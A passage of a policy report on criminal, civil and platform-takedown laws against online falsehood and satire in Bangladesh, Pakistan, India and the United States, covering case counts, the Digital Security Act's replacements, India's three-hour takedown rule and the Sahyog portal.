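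The Business Standard's *Politicians, journos prime targets of DSA cases in 5 years* also gives 21,867 as the official number of people accused. But according to Riaz, the minister gave no such number. The figure appears to come from multiplying the 7,001 cases by the average number of accused per case in the CGS records.

Of the 1,534 accused whose professions CGS knew, 32% were politicians and 29% were journalists. Those shares are probably too high for the accused as a whole, because newspapers are more likely to name a reporter's or party official's profession than a shopkeeper's. If none of the people with unknown professions were politicians or journalists, the shares would fall to 11% and 10%. The records also count some journalists more than once. Riaz reports 451 accused journalists, but Khanna and Epps explain that the same database contains 451 accusations against 396 people.

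At least 28 of the accused were under 18, and police arrested 22 of them. Khadijatul Kubra was 17 when she moderated an online discussion that the authorities considered provocative. Police listed her as an adult in two cases and arrested her in 2022. She spent 14 months in jail before the Supreme Court granted bail, and courts acquitted her in both cases in early 2024.

Riaz gives no conviction rate for the act as a whole, but Khanna and Epps give one for journalists. Of the 222 cases, one ended in a conviction that stood. A court convicted another journalist, but the High Court suspended her case. One in 222 is under half a percent, but only 20 of the cases had ended by mid-2024, so a fairer figure is one conviction in 20 completed cases, or 5%.

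Even fewer cases had finished by August 2022. Courts had closed the cases of 52 of the 2,889 people accused by then, according to The Daily Star's *Cases Under DSA*.

Some courts eventually protected journalists. Hedait Hossain Molla had reported on vote totals in the 2018 election that seemed to exceed the number of voters. Police took more than a year to report that they had no evidence for the allegations, and a tribunal acquitted him. By then he had spent at least 200,000 taka on his defence.

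### Who may start a case

Anyone could file a complaint under the Digital Security Act, including people the post didn't mention. CGS identified the complainant in 859 cases. Police and other government bodies filed 254 of these and people linked to the ruling Awami League filed 263, which together make up 60%. Activists from other named parties filed only nine, according to The Daily Star's *60pc DSA cases filed by agencies, govt or AL activists*.

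This comparison of the ruling party with its rivals is better evidence of selective use than a list of the accused. The act mainly benefited the ruling party, though the comparison doesn't show whether opposition supporters rarely complained or police turned them away.

Many complainants were acting on behalf of politicians, as Riaz's figures show:

| Person allegedly defamed | Cases | Filed by that person or, for ministers, family | Filed by law enforcement | Filed by others |
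|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina | 190 | None listed | 31 | 159 |
| Ministers | 80 | 6 | 8 | 66 |
| Other political leaders | 212 | 93 | 7 | 112 |

In one case, a member of the party's student wing complained about a crude post that suggested Hasina controlled the courts. He argued that it damaged his own reputation as a member of the organisation. Police charged the journalist Lutfur Rahman Shawon, but a forensic report later found that the post had not come from his device.

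If anyone can complain, several people can bring cases over the same post. The photojournalist Shafiqul Islam Kajol shared a newspaper article about an alleged sex scandal involving ruling-party politicians. A member of parliament and two members of the party's young women's wing each filed a case against him. He had to seek bail in each case and spent about eight months in jail.

Not all of the cases were political. A broad right to complain also lets people use the police against personal enemies. Journalists filed 28 of the 222 cases against other journalists, some over feuds between press clubs.

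Limiting complaints to the injured person would have blocked most of the cases about ministers. It would also spare speakers whose targets don't mind the criticism. But an offended minister could still complain, and the limit works poorly for harm to the public. If someone posts a false polling date, thousands of voters may suffer, but none of them has a stronger claim than the others.

A public prosecutor could act for all those voters and reject weak complaints before police arrest anyone, but prosecutors often depend on the government. In Bangladesh, police and officials filed almost as many cases as ruling-party supporters did, so giving the state sole control over complaints would have left much of the problem in place.

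A 2022 ordinance in Pakistan let any member of the public complain about online defamation of a public figure and made the offence non-bailable. The Islamabad High Court struck it down within two months.

### How Bangladesh replaced the act

Bangladesh has replaced its law on online speech several times, and each government has presented the new version as a reform. The Digital Security Act replaced provisions of a 2006 law that critics had called vague, and Hasina's government replaced that act with the Cyber Security Act in September 2023. After protests drove her from office in August 2024, an interim government issued the Cyber Security Ordinance in May 2025. The table uses Khanna and Epps's comparison of the two acts and the ordinance.

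| Offence | Maximum prison term, 2018 act | 2023 act | 2025 ordinance |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, offensive or threatening information meant to annoy or malign someone | 3 years | 2 years | Dropped |
| Propaganda or false information meant to harm the country's image or spread confusion | 3 years | 2 years | Dropped |
| Online defamation | 3 years | Fine only | Dropped |
| Propaganda against the 1971 liberation war, its leader or national symbols | 10 years | 5 years | Dropped |
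| Damaging law and order or communal harmony | 7 years | 5 years | Replaced by an offence of religious or racial hate speech, 2 years |
| Hurting religious feelings | 5 years | 2 years | Replaced by the same hate-speech offence |
| Cyberterrorism | 14 years | 14 years | 10 years |

The 2023 act made most speech offences bailable and non-cognizable, which should have reduced detention. But a separate section still let police arrest people without a warrant if they had reason to believe an offence had taken place. CGS found at least 71 cases against 447 accused under this act by February 2025. The act also allowed all pending cases under the 2018 law to continue, so the repeal of that law did not help people who already faced charges.

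The 2025 ordinance went much further. It dropped offences and limited arrest without a warrant mainly to suspected hacking and attacks on important systems. It kept the 2023 act's ban on filing false complaints and added a rule that only an injured person, someone they had authorised in writing, or a member of a law enforcement agency could start a case. An amendment that October cancelled cases and sentences under most of the 2018 act's speech offences.

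Three weaknesses remain. The hate-speech offence covers posts that create "anxiety", which the ordinance doesn't define. Defamation is still a crime under the ordinary penal code, punishable by up to two years in prison. And party activists who can't file a case themselves can ask a police officer to file it for them.

The Bangladesh Nationalist Party won the February 2026 election. Parliament made the ordinance permanent law by voice vote on 10 April, according to Digibangla Tech's *Cyber Security Statute Strengthened* (2026).

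By then, police were already arresting the new government's critics. Human Rights Watch (2026) described four arrests between 31 March and 17 April. Police arrested Azizul Haque after ruling-party supporters complained about a depiction of the prime minister on his Facebook page. Police said Haque was "spreading misinformation", although the 2025 ordinance had dropped the false-information offences. They first used a general power of arrest in the Criminal Procedure Code, and later also cited the ordinance and an anti-terrorism law. After a complaint from a ruling-party activist, police detained A.M. Hasan Nasim over a cartoon based on a joke that a government lawmaker had made in parliament. He was charged with online blackmail, and a court granted him bail after four days.

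Human Rights Watch thinks some of these cases broke the new rule on complaints. In a June case, police jailed Rezanur Islam, a newspaper editor, over reports alleging corruption by a state minister. The complainant was the treasurer of a local press club, not the minister, according to IANS's *Bangladesh journalist jailed over reports targeting state minister* (2026). The case would comply with the rule only if the minister had authorised the treasurer in writing.

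The Bangladeshi rights group Odhikar counted 18 arrests, about two a month, for criticism of the prime minister, ministers or other government representatives between 17 February and 13 November 2026 (IANS, *18 arrested for criticising PM, other ministers since BNP came to power*, 2026). Under the 2018 act, CGS recorded 229 arrests, nearly four a month, in cases over alleged defamation of Hasina or her ministers. The two groups count differently, so this is weak evidence that the narrower law has helped, but it would be wrong to say that nothing has changed.

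The improvement may not last. In September 2026, the government proposed amendments that would make publishing reports that officials consider unverified a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. They would also let the authorities block journalists' work and deregister news outlets, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Bangladeshi journalists face 10-year jail terms for ‘unverified’ reporting* (2026). A group of rights organisations wrote in Front Line Defenders' *Draft Cyber Protection (Amendment) Act 2026 poses serious risk* that the draft would bring back several provisions of the 2018 act. The draft was still a proposal in mid-November.

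Under a ban on unverified reports, prosecutors wouldn't have to show that a story was false, so a reporter could go to prison for an accurate story that officials refused to confirm.

### Pakistan's false-information offence

Pakistan added a false-information offence to its Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act in January 2025. It covers information that a person knows or "has reason to believe" is false and that is likely to cause fear, panic, disorder or unrest. The penalty is up to three years in prison, a fine of up to two million rupees (about US$7,000), or both. The words "reason to believe" extend the offence to people who are careless about the truth, and prosecutors need to show only that harm was likely.

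Investigators used the new offence within weeks. In March 2025, they arrested Farhan Mallick, founder of the online news channel Raftar, and accused him of it, among other offences. He spent more than two weeks in custody before a court granted bail.

The heaviest known sentences involving the offence went to two human rights lawyers, Imaan Mazari and her husband, Hadi Ali Chattha. In January 2026, an Islamabad court gave each of them prison terms totalling 17 years over social media posts dating back to 2021. Some of the posts blamed the security forces for enforced disappearances.

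The false-information offence accounts for only two of the 17 years, so repealing it would have left the other 15 in place. The court imposed ten years for cyberterrorism and five for glorifying an offence, both of which were in the act before 2025. The new offence can't lawfully apply to anything the couple posted before it existed. As in Azad's case in Bangladesh, the charge with the longest prison term came from a section on terrorism, which critics of false-news laws may overlook.

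### Four types of penalty, and a count of jailed journalists

CIMA examined 105 laws from 78 countries and identified four types of penalty that could harm the press. Prison is not the most common penalty. The table lists the four types from most to least common.

| Penalty | Example |
|---|---|
| Fines | Ethiopia can fine someone with more than 5,000 followers up to 100,000 birr for spreading disinformation on social media |
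| Imprisonment | Cambodia allows up to two years for sharing false information |
| Removal, suspension or forced correction | Egypt can suspend broadcasters that spread "fake news" |
| Administrative burdens | Belarus requires media organisations to register and online forums to identify people who post comments |

Democracies also use prison terms. Denmark amended its penal code in 2019 to allow up to 12 years in prison for disinformation that helps a foreign state influence public opinion. CIMA is concerned that governments with weaker courts can cite such laws to justify their own.

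CIMA also reports the Committee to Protect Journalists' counts of journalists jailed on false-information charges, which total 22 for 2011–2015 and 225 for 2016–2022. The second total is probably a sum of annual counts, since it averages 32 a year, close to the counts of 28 for 2018 and 39 for 2022. If so, a journalist who spent three years in prison is counted three times. The increase is still large, but 225 probably overstates the number of people jailed.

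The counts also miss most short detentions, because they record only who is in prison on 1 December each year.

### Whether fines or civil claims avoid the problem

The best argument for criminal penalties concerns lies that cause serious harm. Suppose a man invents a story that two strangers in a village have kidnapped a child, because he wants a mob to attack them. If the mob kills them, a fine would be far too lenient. Their families could sue him, but he may have no money, and if he posted anonymously they may never learn his name. Police can trace the account, and the threat of prison may deter someone who has no money to lose in a lawsuit.

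Some people in Bangladesh used the Digital Security Act against ordinary wrongdoing. Of the 908 cases over Facebook posts and comments in Riaz's data, 95 concerned harassment and 77 concerned financial fraud. Abolishing the act without keeping offences for such conduct would have left those victims with less protection.

But fraud, harassment and incitement to violence can all be crimes without a general ban on falsehoods. The man in the village could face a charge of incitement whether or not his story was true. A separate falsehood offence is needed mainly for deliberate lies that other crimes don't cover, such as a fake polling date where election law doesn't cover it. Legislators could limit the offence to such lies and have suspects summoned instead of arrested.

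Even without a prison sentence, a fine can close a newsroom. Bangladesh's 2023 act removed prison for online defamation and raised the maximum fine fivefold to 2.5 million taka, about US$23,000. New graduates in Bangladesh earned roughly 20,000 to 30,000 taka a month in 2022, so the maximum equaled about seven to ten years of a young reporter's pay. In Malaysia, a court fined the news site Malaysiakini 500,000 ringgit, about US$124,000, over comments its readers had posted. The site paid with public donations, which a less popular outlet might not have raised.

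Using civil claims instead of criminal charges would remove more of the problem. Police can't arrest someone because a politician has sued, and the claimant usually has to be the injured person, so 66 strangers couldn't have brought cases on behalf of Hasina's ministers. The claimant also has to pay a lawyer, which discourages people who only want to show loyalty to a party.

The cost of suing discourages a rich minister much less than it does most people. He can sue a local paper for more than it is worth and prolong the case until the paper runs out of money, even if its story is true. Civil claims therefore work best with a cap on damages and a quick way for judges to dismiss weak cases at the claimant's expense. They also do little about lies that harm many people slightly. A voter who missed an election because of a false date, for example, has little reason to pay for a lawsuit.

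## Orders to platforms: deadlines, automation and secrecy

A government can order a platform to remove a post without arresting or suing the person who wrote it. India has done this on a very large scale since February 2026, when it cut the deadline for platforms to comply from 36 hours to three. The new deadline came in rules about AI, but it covers all unlawful content.

### How a takedown order works

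Safe harbour is usually conditional, so a platform that learns about unlawful material and leaves it up can lose its immunity. In India, the government treats a notice from an authorised official as enough to start the clock. A typical order works like this:

1. An official finds a post and decides that it breaks a law.
2. The official sends the platform a notice with a link to the post.
3. The platform has three hours to remove the post or block it for users in India.
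4. If the platform refuses, it risks losing its immunity. It isn't automatically guilty of anything, because someone would still have to bring a case and persuade a court that the post was unlawful.
5. The author finds out afterwards, often from a short message about a "legal request".

The executive makes this decision, so only the platform can check it before it takes effect, by refusing a bad order. Three features of the system discourage platforms from refusing.

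The deadline leaves platforms little time to check the content. An order that arrives at 2 a.m. must be carried out by 5 a.m., and to assess a joke in Marathi about a state minister, the platform needs someone on duty who reads Marathi, follows local politics and knows the law. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, predicted "automated over-removal" in a statement carried by NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users*.

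The author also gets no warning. Authors often know best why a post is lawful. They may know, for instance, that a disputed figure comes from the ministry's own report. If they learn of the order only after the removal, the platform has to decide without that information.

Finally, officials face no penalty for a wrongful order, so an officer who flags ten scams and two political cartoons has no incentive to leave out the cartoons.

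### What it costs to keep a lawful post

Suppose an officer orders a platform to remove a comedian's lawful reel. The reel would earn the platform $20 in advertising, and a lawyer would charge $50 to review it. If the platform keeps it up, there is a one in 1,000 chance of a court case that costs $500,000. If the platform removes it, there is a one in ten chance that the comedian complains, and answering him costs $10. These figures are invented to illustrate the platform's incentives.

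| Expected cost to the platform | Keep the reel | Remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | $50 | $0 |
| Court case | $500 | $0 |
| Lost advertising | $0 | $20 |
| Answering the comedian | $0 | $1 |
| Total | $550 | $21 |

Keeping the reel costs the platform about 26 times as much as removing it, even though the reel is lawful. If the platform skipped the legal review, keeping the reel would be cheaper only if the chance of a court case were below about one in 24,000. If it paid for the review, removal would be cheaper even with no risk of a case, because the review alone costs more than the reel earns.

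The table leaves out what the reel is worth to the comedian and his viewers, because the platform doesn't bear that loss. A penalty for wrongful removal would make the platform bear some of it. If 30% of authors claimed $2,000 each, the expected cost of removal would rise to $621, and keeping the reel would be cheaper for the platform. But platforms would also hesitate to remove real scams whenever they couldn't quickly tell whether a post was lawful.

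Bad publicity can have a similar effect for famous people, but most people whose posts are blocked can't generate enough of it. In May 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, blocked a reel of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi with C. Joseph Vijay, the chief minister of Tamil Nadu. It restored the reel after widespread criticism, according to Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site.

### India's rules on synthetic content

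India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued the new rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They regulate "synthetically generated information", which means audio or visual material that someone has created or altered with a computer so that it appears real, and that shows a person or event people are likely to take for a real one. The definition leaves out text, as Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) points out, but the older rules on unlawful content still cover it.

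The definition has three exclusions:

- Routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction, that doesn't materially change the meaning.
- Routine or good-faith preparation of documents, presentations and teaching materials, unless it produces a false document.
- Changes that improve accessibility, clarity or translation without altering any material part of the content.

None of them mentions satire. The definition excludes an obvious cartoon because nobody would mistake it for a recording, but it would probably cover a realistic AI video of a prime minister dancing on a banknote.

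Platforms that offer tools for making or spreading synthetic material must use technical measures to block some kinds altogether, including child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, false documents, and material that helps people obtain explosives or weapons. They must also block false depictions of people or events that are "likely to deceive". Nanda (2026) objects in *Regulating Artificially Generated Media* that this last threshold is low and subjective, since a depiction can break the rule without harming anyone. Applying it also requires judging context, which automated filters do badly.

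Other synthetic material may stay up if it carries a prominent label and, where feasible, permanent metadata identifying the tool used to make it. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask people whether their uploads are synthetic and check the answers.

Another provision lets a platform reveal a user's identity to someone who complains as a victim of prohibited synthetic content. Nanda notes that no court or official has to approve the disclosure. A politician shown in a satirical deepfake might claim to be a victim and learn who made it.

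The new deadlines reach well beyond AI. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of answers to common questions, lists the changes:

| What the platform receives | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or government notice about any unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, sexual content, morphed images or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Other complaints that ask for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
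| General complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

The two-hour deadline for intimate images is well justified, because an image can spread to a victim's family and colleagues in an afternoon, and a reviewer can usually recognise one at a glance. The three-hour deadline for everything else is much harder to justify. *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* (Hairsine, 2026) explains that the authorities can order the removal of content that is illegal under any Indian law.

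The rules also state that a platform does not lose its safe harbour by removing content, even with automated tools. In the comedian example, the platform therefore faces no legal risk if it removes the content. Nanda doubts that a ministry's rules can guarantee this protection, because the act itself gives immunity only to companies that don't select or modify what users send.

### Two legal routes and one portal

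Indian officials can get a post removed under two sections of the Information Technology Act of 2000. One of them, Section 69A, lets the central government block content on specified grounds, such as national security and public order. The government must give written reasons and follow a set procedure, but the orders are confidential. Pranesh Prakash, a co-founder of the Centre for Internet and Society, argues that most of these orders are unconstitutional because users have little chance to be heard and never see a public, reasoned order (The Siasat Daily, *Govt orders mass takedown of social media posts criticising, mocking PM Modi*).

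Section 79(3)(b), part of India's safe-harbour provision, removes a platform's immunity if the platform fails to take down unlawful material after the government notifies it. Gupta, a lawyer who has challenged the government's internet rules in court, writes in *Three Justifications—and the AI Accelerant—of India’s Digital Censorship Infrastructure* (2026) that an October 2023 MeitY memorandum reinterpreted this clause as an independent power to order takedowns. The clause is useful to officials because it covers any unlawful content and state police forces can use it.

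Most of these notices go through Sahyog, an online portal that the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre opened in October 2024. Officers fill in a form, and the portal generates a legal notice and sends it to the platform. The government added some safeguards in November 2025. MeitY's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* described them as making removals transparent, proportionate and accountable. A police notice must now give reasons and come from an officer of at least the rank of deputy inspector general. The government also says ministries and states review their notices periodically. But according to The Wire, an Indian news site, the portal's user manual describes no independent review before an official orders a removal, and it doesn't list journalists or content creators among the main stakeholders.

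Meta has connected its systems to the portal. When an official flags a post there, Meta's software can remove it without an employee reviewing it. This saves Meta the expense of human review, but nobody there can notice if the official pasted the wrong link or misunderstood a joke.

News reports generally say that Meta set up the connection to meet the three-hour deadline. But according to Alt News, the government's Press Information Bureau said in August 2026 that the connection dated from 2025 and that Meta had asked for it. If it does date from 2025, the AI rules can't have caused it, although they gave Meta a stronger reason to rely on it.

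Some automatic removals may happen without an order. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) concludes that Meta now seems to restrict content proactively. Instagram repeatedly removed an Alt News post that named Burhan Wani, a Kashmiri militant whom security forces killed in 2016, but left up a version without his name, which suggests a keyword filter. Alt News asked Meta whether it had a list of banned words or a government order, and received no answer.

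These systems also make mistakes that help nobody. For a few hours, Meta restricted a video of Prime Minister Narendra Modi addressing students, then apologised for a technical glitch.

### How many orders there were

The numbers rose sharply in 2026, but the available counts measure different things.

| What the source counted | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Orders through Sahyog to 19 platforms | 2,312 | October 2024 to October 2025 |
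| Orders to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube | Nearly 195,000 | March to July 2026 |
| Links that the government flagged for takedown | 298,000 | March to July 2026 |
| Items that Meta restricted in India | 28,000 | January to June 2025 |
| Items that Meta restricted in India | 41,400 | July to December 2025 |
| Items that Meta restricted in India | 5.44 million | January to June 2026 |

The first two figures come from data that the Indian Express newspaper obtained. The News Minute's *1 takedown order every 68 seconds* puts the average at about six orders a day in the earlier period and 1,275 a day in the later one, more than 200 times as many. This comparison probably overstates the growth because the later count includes some orders sent outside the portal. The two counts also cover different platforms. According to Ajmal IAS Academy, an exam-preparation site citing the newspaper The Hindu,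 WhatsApp received 1,392 of the earlier 2,312 orders, and the later count excludes WhatsApp.

A more serious problem is that orders can vary widely in size, with a single order covering hundreds of posts or accounts. But if the government flagged 298,000 links in the same months as the 195,000 orders, those orders averaged only about 1.5 links each. Officials may have sent a few long lists in the first year and many orders for single links in the second.

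Counting posts instead of orders gives a smaller increase. The Home Ministry's annual report for 2024–25 recorded just over 111,000 pieces of content blocked under section 79(3)(b) by March 2025, including through the portal. If that total covers twelve months, the monthly figure still rose more than sixfold, from about 9,000 to about 60,000. If it covers a longer period, the increase is larger.

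Meta's own figures need similar caution. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million* (2026) reports that India came second only to Indonesia, which had 20.6 million. Meta explains on its transparency page that its report now includes content that a few countries require it to restrict automatically and at scale, so part of the jump could reflect a change in what it counts. India's total is also about 18 times the number of links the government flagged, though the two figures cover slightly different periods. Copies of flagged posts and automatic filters could explain the gap, but Meta hasn't published enough detail to show whether they do.

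### The satire and protest removals

In 2026, Indian users lost access to cartoons, impersonations, news reports and videos of protests. The legal basis differs from case to case, and the people who posted the material often never learn it, but news coverage often blames the AI rules for all of this. The three-hour deadline is in the rule that governs court orders and section 79(3)(b) notices, so it doesn't appear to apply to section 69A orders.

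The table covers the best-documented cases. "Probably" marks those where the legal basis is inferred from who gave the order or how they handled it.

| What users in India lost | Date in 2026 | Legal basis | Could the three-hour deadline apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wire's cartoon about Modi avoiding parliament | 9 February | Probably section 69A | No, the rules were not yet in force |
| The Wire's cartoon about Modi's Israeli medal | 28 February | Unknown "legal demand" | Unknown |
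| Nine satirical posts by the Congress party | February | Unknown | Unknown |
| Satish Acharya's cartoons | March | MeitY orders, so probably section 69A | Probably not |
| Pulkit Mani's impersonation of Modi | March | Unknown "legal demand" | Unknown |
| A student's reel about an airport opening | 30 March | Section 69A | No |
| The Cockroach Janta Party's X account | May | National-security grounds, so probably section 69A | Probably not |
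| A report on land for a data centre | 22 May | Section 79(3)(b) | Yes |
| The Wire's posts on a US indictment, Kashmir and a banned film | July | 2021 IT Rules, so probably section 79(3)(b) | Yes |
| A student's parody song about unemployment | August | Section 79(3)(b) | Yes |
| A reel of police trying to detain a woman | 11 October | Unknown | Unknown |

The Wire's first cartoon, which was animated, mocked Modi for staying away from parliament during a row over China. Platforms blocked it the day before the government issued the AI rules. The Wire learned informally that the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting had asked for the removal. Two days later, at a hearing, a committee of officials told its founding editor that the cartoon spread rumours or unverified information that would affect India's defence, security and foreign relations. This was an accusation of falsehood, like those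 made under anti-falsehood laws, but the officials didn't identify the rumour.

The Congress posts are the most clearly connected to AI, because the party said it had made them with AI. Nobody has published the orders, so it's unclear whether officials objected to the posts because they were synthetic or because they mocked Modi. Some of the removals could have happened before 20 February.

Mani's reel drew 16 million views in under 48 hours and disappeared within three days. The Wire's *The Limits of Creativity in Modi's Creator Economy* attributes the removal to a three-hour takedown order under the new rules. The notice viewers saw mentioned only a legal demand. Mani was performing the impersonation himself, so the definition of synthetic content shouldn't have covered the reel. He told The Wire that he now makes hardly any reels about political figures. His main worry was losing his whole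 account.

In March, Acharya received two notices in three days over cartoons about Modi's silence on the American and Israeli war on Iran. Both notices cited India's IT ministry, MeitY. In a separate case, Mumbai's cybercrime police asked X to remove his drawing of state institutions protecting the billionaire Gautam Adani, according to *Shrinking Digital Space for Humor, Satire, Parody, Sarcasm, and Irony in India* by SFLC.in, a digital rights group that collects such cases.

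In a reel about Modi opening an airport near Delhi, the student complained that organisers had taken students there to fill the crowd and had offered them biscuits and attendance marks for the classes they missed. Gupta reports that MeitY blocked the reel under section 69A. It is hard to see how her complaint threatened national security or public order.

The Cockroach Janta Party began as a joke after India's Chief Justice made a remark that people took as comparing unemployed young people to cockroaches. It then led large protests over leaked exam papers, and the education minister resigned on 25 July. X had withheld the party's account in May after the Intelligence Bureau raised security concerns. The founder went to the Delhi High Court, which ordered X to restore the account after the government conceded that its immediate concerns about examinations had passed. In July, Instagram made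 the party's page temporarily unavailable, citing a legal request.

An international group of environmental reporters posted the data-centre report, a piece of investigative journalism, on Instagram, where it had more than 2.5 million views in four days. According to *India*, an account on the documentation site ecoi.net, the group received a notice citing section 79(3)(b) with no explanation of what was unlawful. The video stayed available on YouTube.

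The blocking of The Wire's posts from July and August fits the new system best. Facebook and Instagram generally cited the 2021 IT Rules, and often an automated system as well. One blocked clip, from parliament's television channel, showed an opposition politician speaking in parliament. In August, both platforms withheld posts about a delayed sentencing hearing in New York within hours of publication. The articles stayed online, as did some of the same posts on X.

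Speed mattered much less in other cases. Instagram withheld a post by The Wire about alleged Chinese encroachment 39 days after it went up. A video that the satirist Sunil Sharma posted on 21 May stayed up until 21 July. If officials can leave a post alone for two months, there is no obvious reason to give the platform only three hours to consider it.

The student with the parody song, whom SFLC.in identifies as Sakhi, had also posted a reel mocking police efforts to keep protesters away from a site in Delhi. Instagram removed both reels, which had drawn millions of views. The October reel showed a woman clinging to a pole as police tried to detain her at a protest. More than 11 million people had watched it, and Instagram restricted it in India the next day. By mid-October, SFLC.in had documented over 200 removals connected with the protests.

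The authorities targeted accounts on the right as well as the left. The Siasat Daily reports that platforms blocked accounts linked to two far-right activists who had criticised the government's university regulations. These cases are consistent with selective action against critics, whatever their politics.

### How much the AI rules caused

The rules' AI provisions probably caused few of these removals. Most of the posts were drawings, performances or real footage, and no published order relies on the definition of synthetic content. The Congress posts are the main possible exception.

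The government had also begun removing far more content before the rules existed. Gupta reports that MeitY's blocking orders rose from about 6,000 a year before late 2023 to 12,600 in 2024 and 24,300 in 2025. According to Madhyamam, officials attributed the rise to misleading posts, especially AI-made ones. But the orders peaked during India's armed conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, which suggests the conflict was at least as important.

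The three-hour deadline is a more plausible cause, at least for removals under section 79(3)(b). It applied from late February, and the surge in orders followed. But the exam protests began in June, and according to The Wire, a senior official told the Indian Express that a "considerable share" of the orders came as the protests gathered momentum. No monthly figures are available to separate the two effects. A deadline also affects how platforms respond to orders more directly than how many orders officials send, though it may have encouraged officials to send more by making the results quick and reliable.

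A government could have sent all the section 79(3)(b) notices under the old 36-hour limit. The new rules gave platforms less time to question the notices, through a measure that the government presented as protection against deepfakes.

### The government's reasons

The government could cite real harms. In January 2026, X's Grok image tool produced sexualised pictures of thousands of women and children in India, according to Gupta. Fraudsters also use cloned voices and faked celebrity endorsements to steal people's savings. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, told parliament in August that the rules were a response to such harms. He said users could complain first to a platform's grievance officer and then to a government appeals forum (IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026)).

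The Press Information Bureau defended the number of orders as small for the size of the Indian internet. According to Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026), the bureau reasoned that Meta's users in India, about 600 million people, produce 78,703 pieces of content every 68 seconds, so it is reasonable to expect one of those to be unlawful. This fairly answers the claim that the total alone proves censorship, but it doesn't show that the posts officials chose were unlawful.

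The bureau also said most of the unlawful content the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre flagged over two years involved financial fraud, child sexual abuse material or offences against women and children. But state governments flagged 82% of the links between March and July, and the centre flagged 17%, or about 51,000. The government hasn't published a breakdown of what the states flagged.

SFLC.in found that most of the removals it recorded after the youth protests were political. Its data has the opposite bias, because people who run fake investment pages don't report their removal to a digital rights group. Both accounts could be true, since political posts could make up a small share of all removals and still number in the thousands.

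In October, a senior MeitY official said that the ministry was not issuing takedown orders (Hindustan Times, *Takedown orders not issued by Meity*, 2026). Other agencies do send most notices through the portal. But Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that in late November or early December, X told the film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy it had restricted his satirical post at MeitY's request.

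Secrecy makes these disputes hard to settle, because a user who doesn't know which agency ordered a restriction, or under which law, can hardly write a useful appeal. Meta generally tells users which authority asked for a restriction, but not in India, where it cites legal obligations and regulatory considerations. X used to give researchers copies of the orders it received, but has stopped. Journalists who filed freedom-of-information requests about the portal got no reply, and only one police station answered the questions they sent to the Delhi police.

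### The Karnataka ruling and the stalled appeals

X challenged the portal in the Karnataka High Court. It argued that section 79(3)(b) only sets out when a platform loses its immunity, and that officials who want to block content must use section 69A and follow its safeguards. In September 2025, Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the case. He held that the portal had a legal basis and served the public good, and that X, as a foreign company, could not invoke a right to free speech that India's constitution gives to citizens.

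The second point shows a weakness in relying on platforms to defend their users. On this reasoning, a platform that receives an order can't claim the author's constitutional right, and the author often doesn't see the order.

X and DigiPub, an association of digital news publishers, each appealed. Kunal Kamra, the comedian who helped defeat the government's fact-check unit, and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani brought separate challenges in the Bombay High Court. On 22 July 2026, the Supreme Court paused all four cases while it considered the government's request to transfer them there, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The Bombay court adjourned its two cases indefinitely on 11 September (Benwal, 2026, in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*).

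The pause stopped the challenges, but officials can keep using the portal to send notices whose legality the Supreme Court hasn't decided. A single hearing there could eventually produce one answer for the whole country. X is also resisting pressure to join the portal, and in August it asked the Gujarat High Court to change a direction to do so, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

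Individual authors have had some success in court. One order blocked the parody account @DrNimoYadav, including years of unrelated jokes. The Delhi High Court later allowed X to restore the account, while certain posts stayed blocked. But few people can afford a lawyer to contest the blocking of a meme.

### The American 48-hour rule

The Take It Down Act, which the United States passed in May 2025, also sets a short deadline, but only for intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Only the person shown, or someone acting for them, can make the request. Because of these limits, an official can't use the act to order the removal of a cartoon.

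| | India's three-hour rule | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Anything unlawful | Intimate images published without consent |
| Who can trigger it | Courts and authorised officials | The person shown, or their representative |
| Consequence of ignoring it | Possible loss of safe harbour | Action by the Federal Trade Commission, including fines |
| Prior notice to the author | Not required | Not required |
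| Specific penalty for a false notice | None | None |

The act has few protections against false notices. The person complaining has to sign the request, identify the image, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that the image was published without consent. The act doesn't give the author a way to contest the removal, and it protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith. American copyright law, by contrast, lets users send a counter-notice that can get their material restored, and people who knowingly misrepresent that material is infringing can be liable for damages.

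President Donald Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the law for himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. Most satire about him contains no intimate imagery, so an honest reviewer could reject a request to remove it in seconds. The main advantage of a narrow category is that platforms can easily check notices and refuse bad ones. That advantage disappears if a platform removes reported material without reviewing it, and the act does not penalize platforms for doing so.

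## Bans on political deepfakes and the treatment of satire

Some legislatures have tried to avoid ruling on what is true by banning realistic fabrications of a person instead of false claims.

Suppose that shortly before an election, someone posts an AI video of a health minister admitting that her ministry hid 2,000 deaths. Under a deepfake law, a court only has to find out whether the minister made the admission. That is usually easier than finding out whether the ministry hid the deaths, as an anti-falsehood law would require, because the court doesn't need the ministry's own records.

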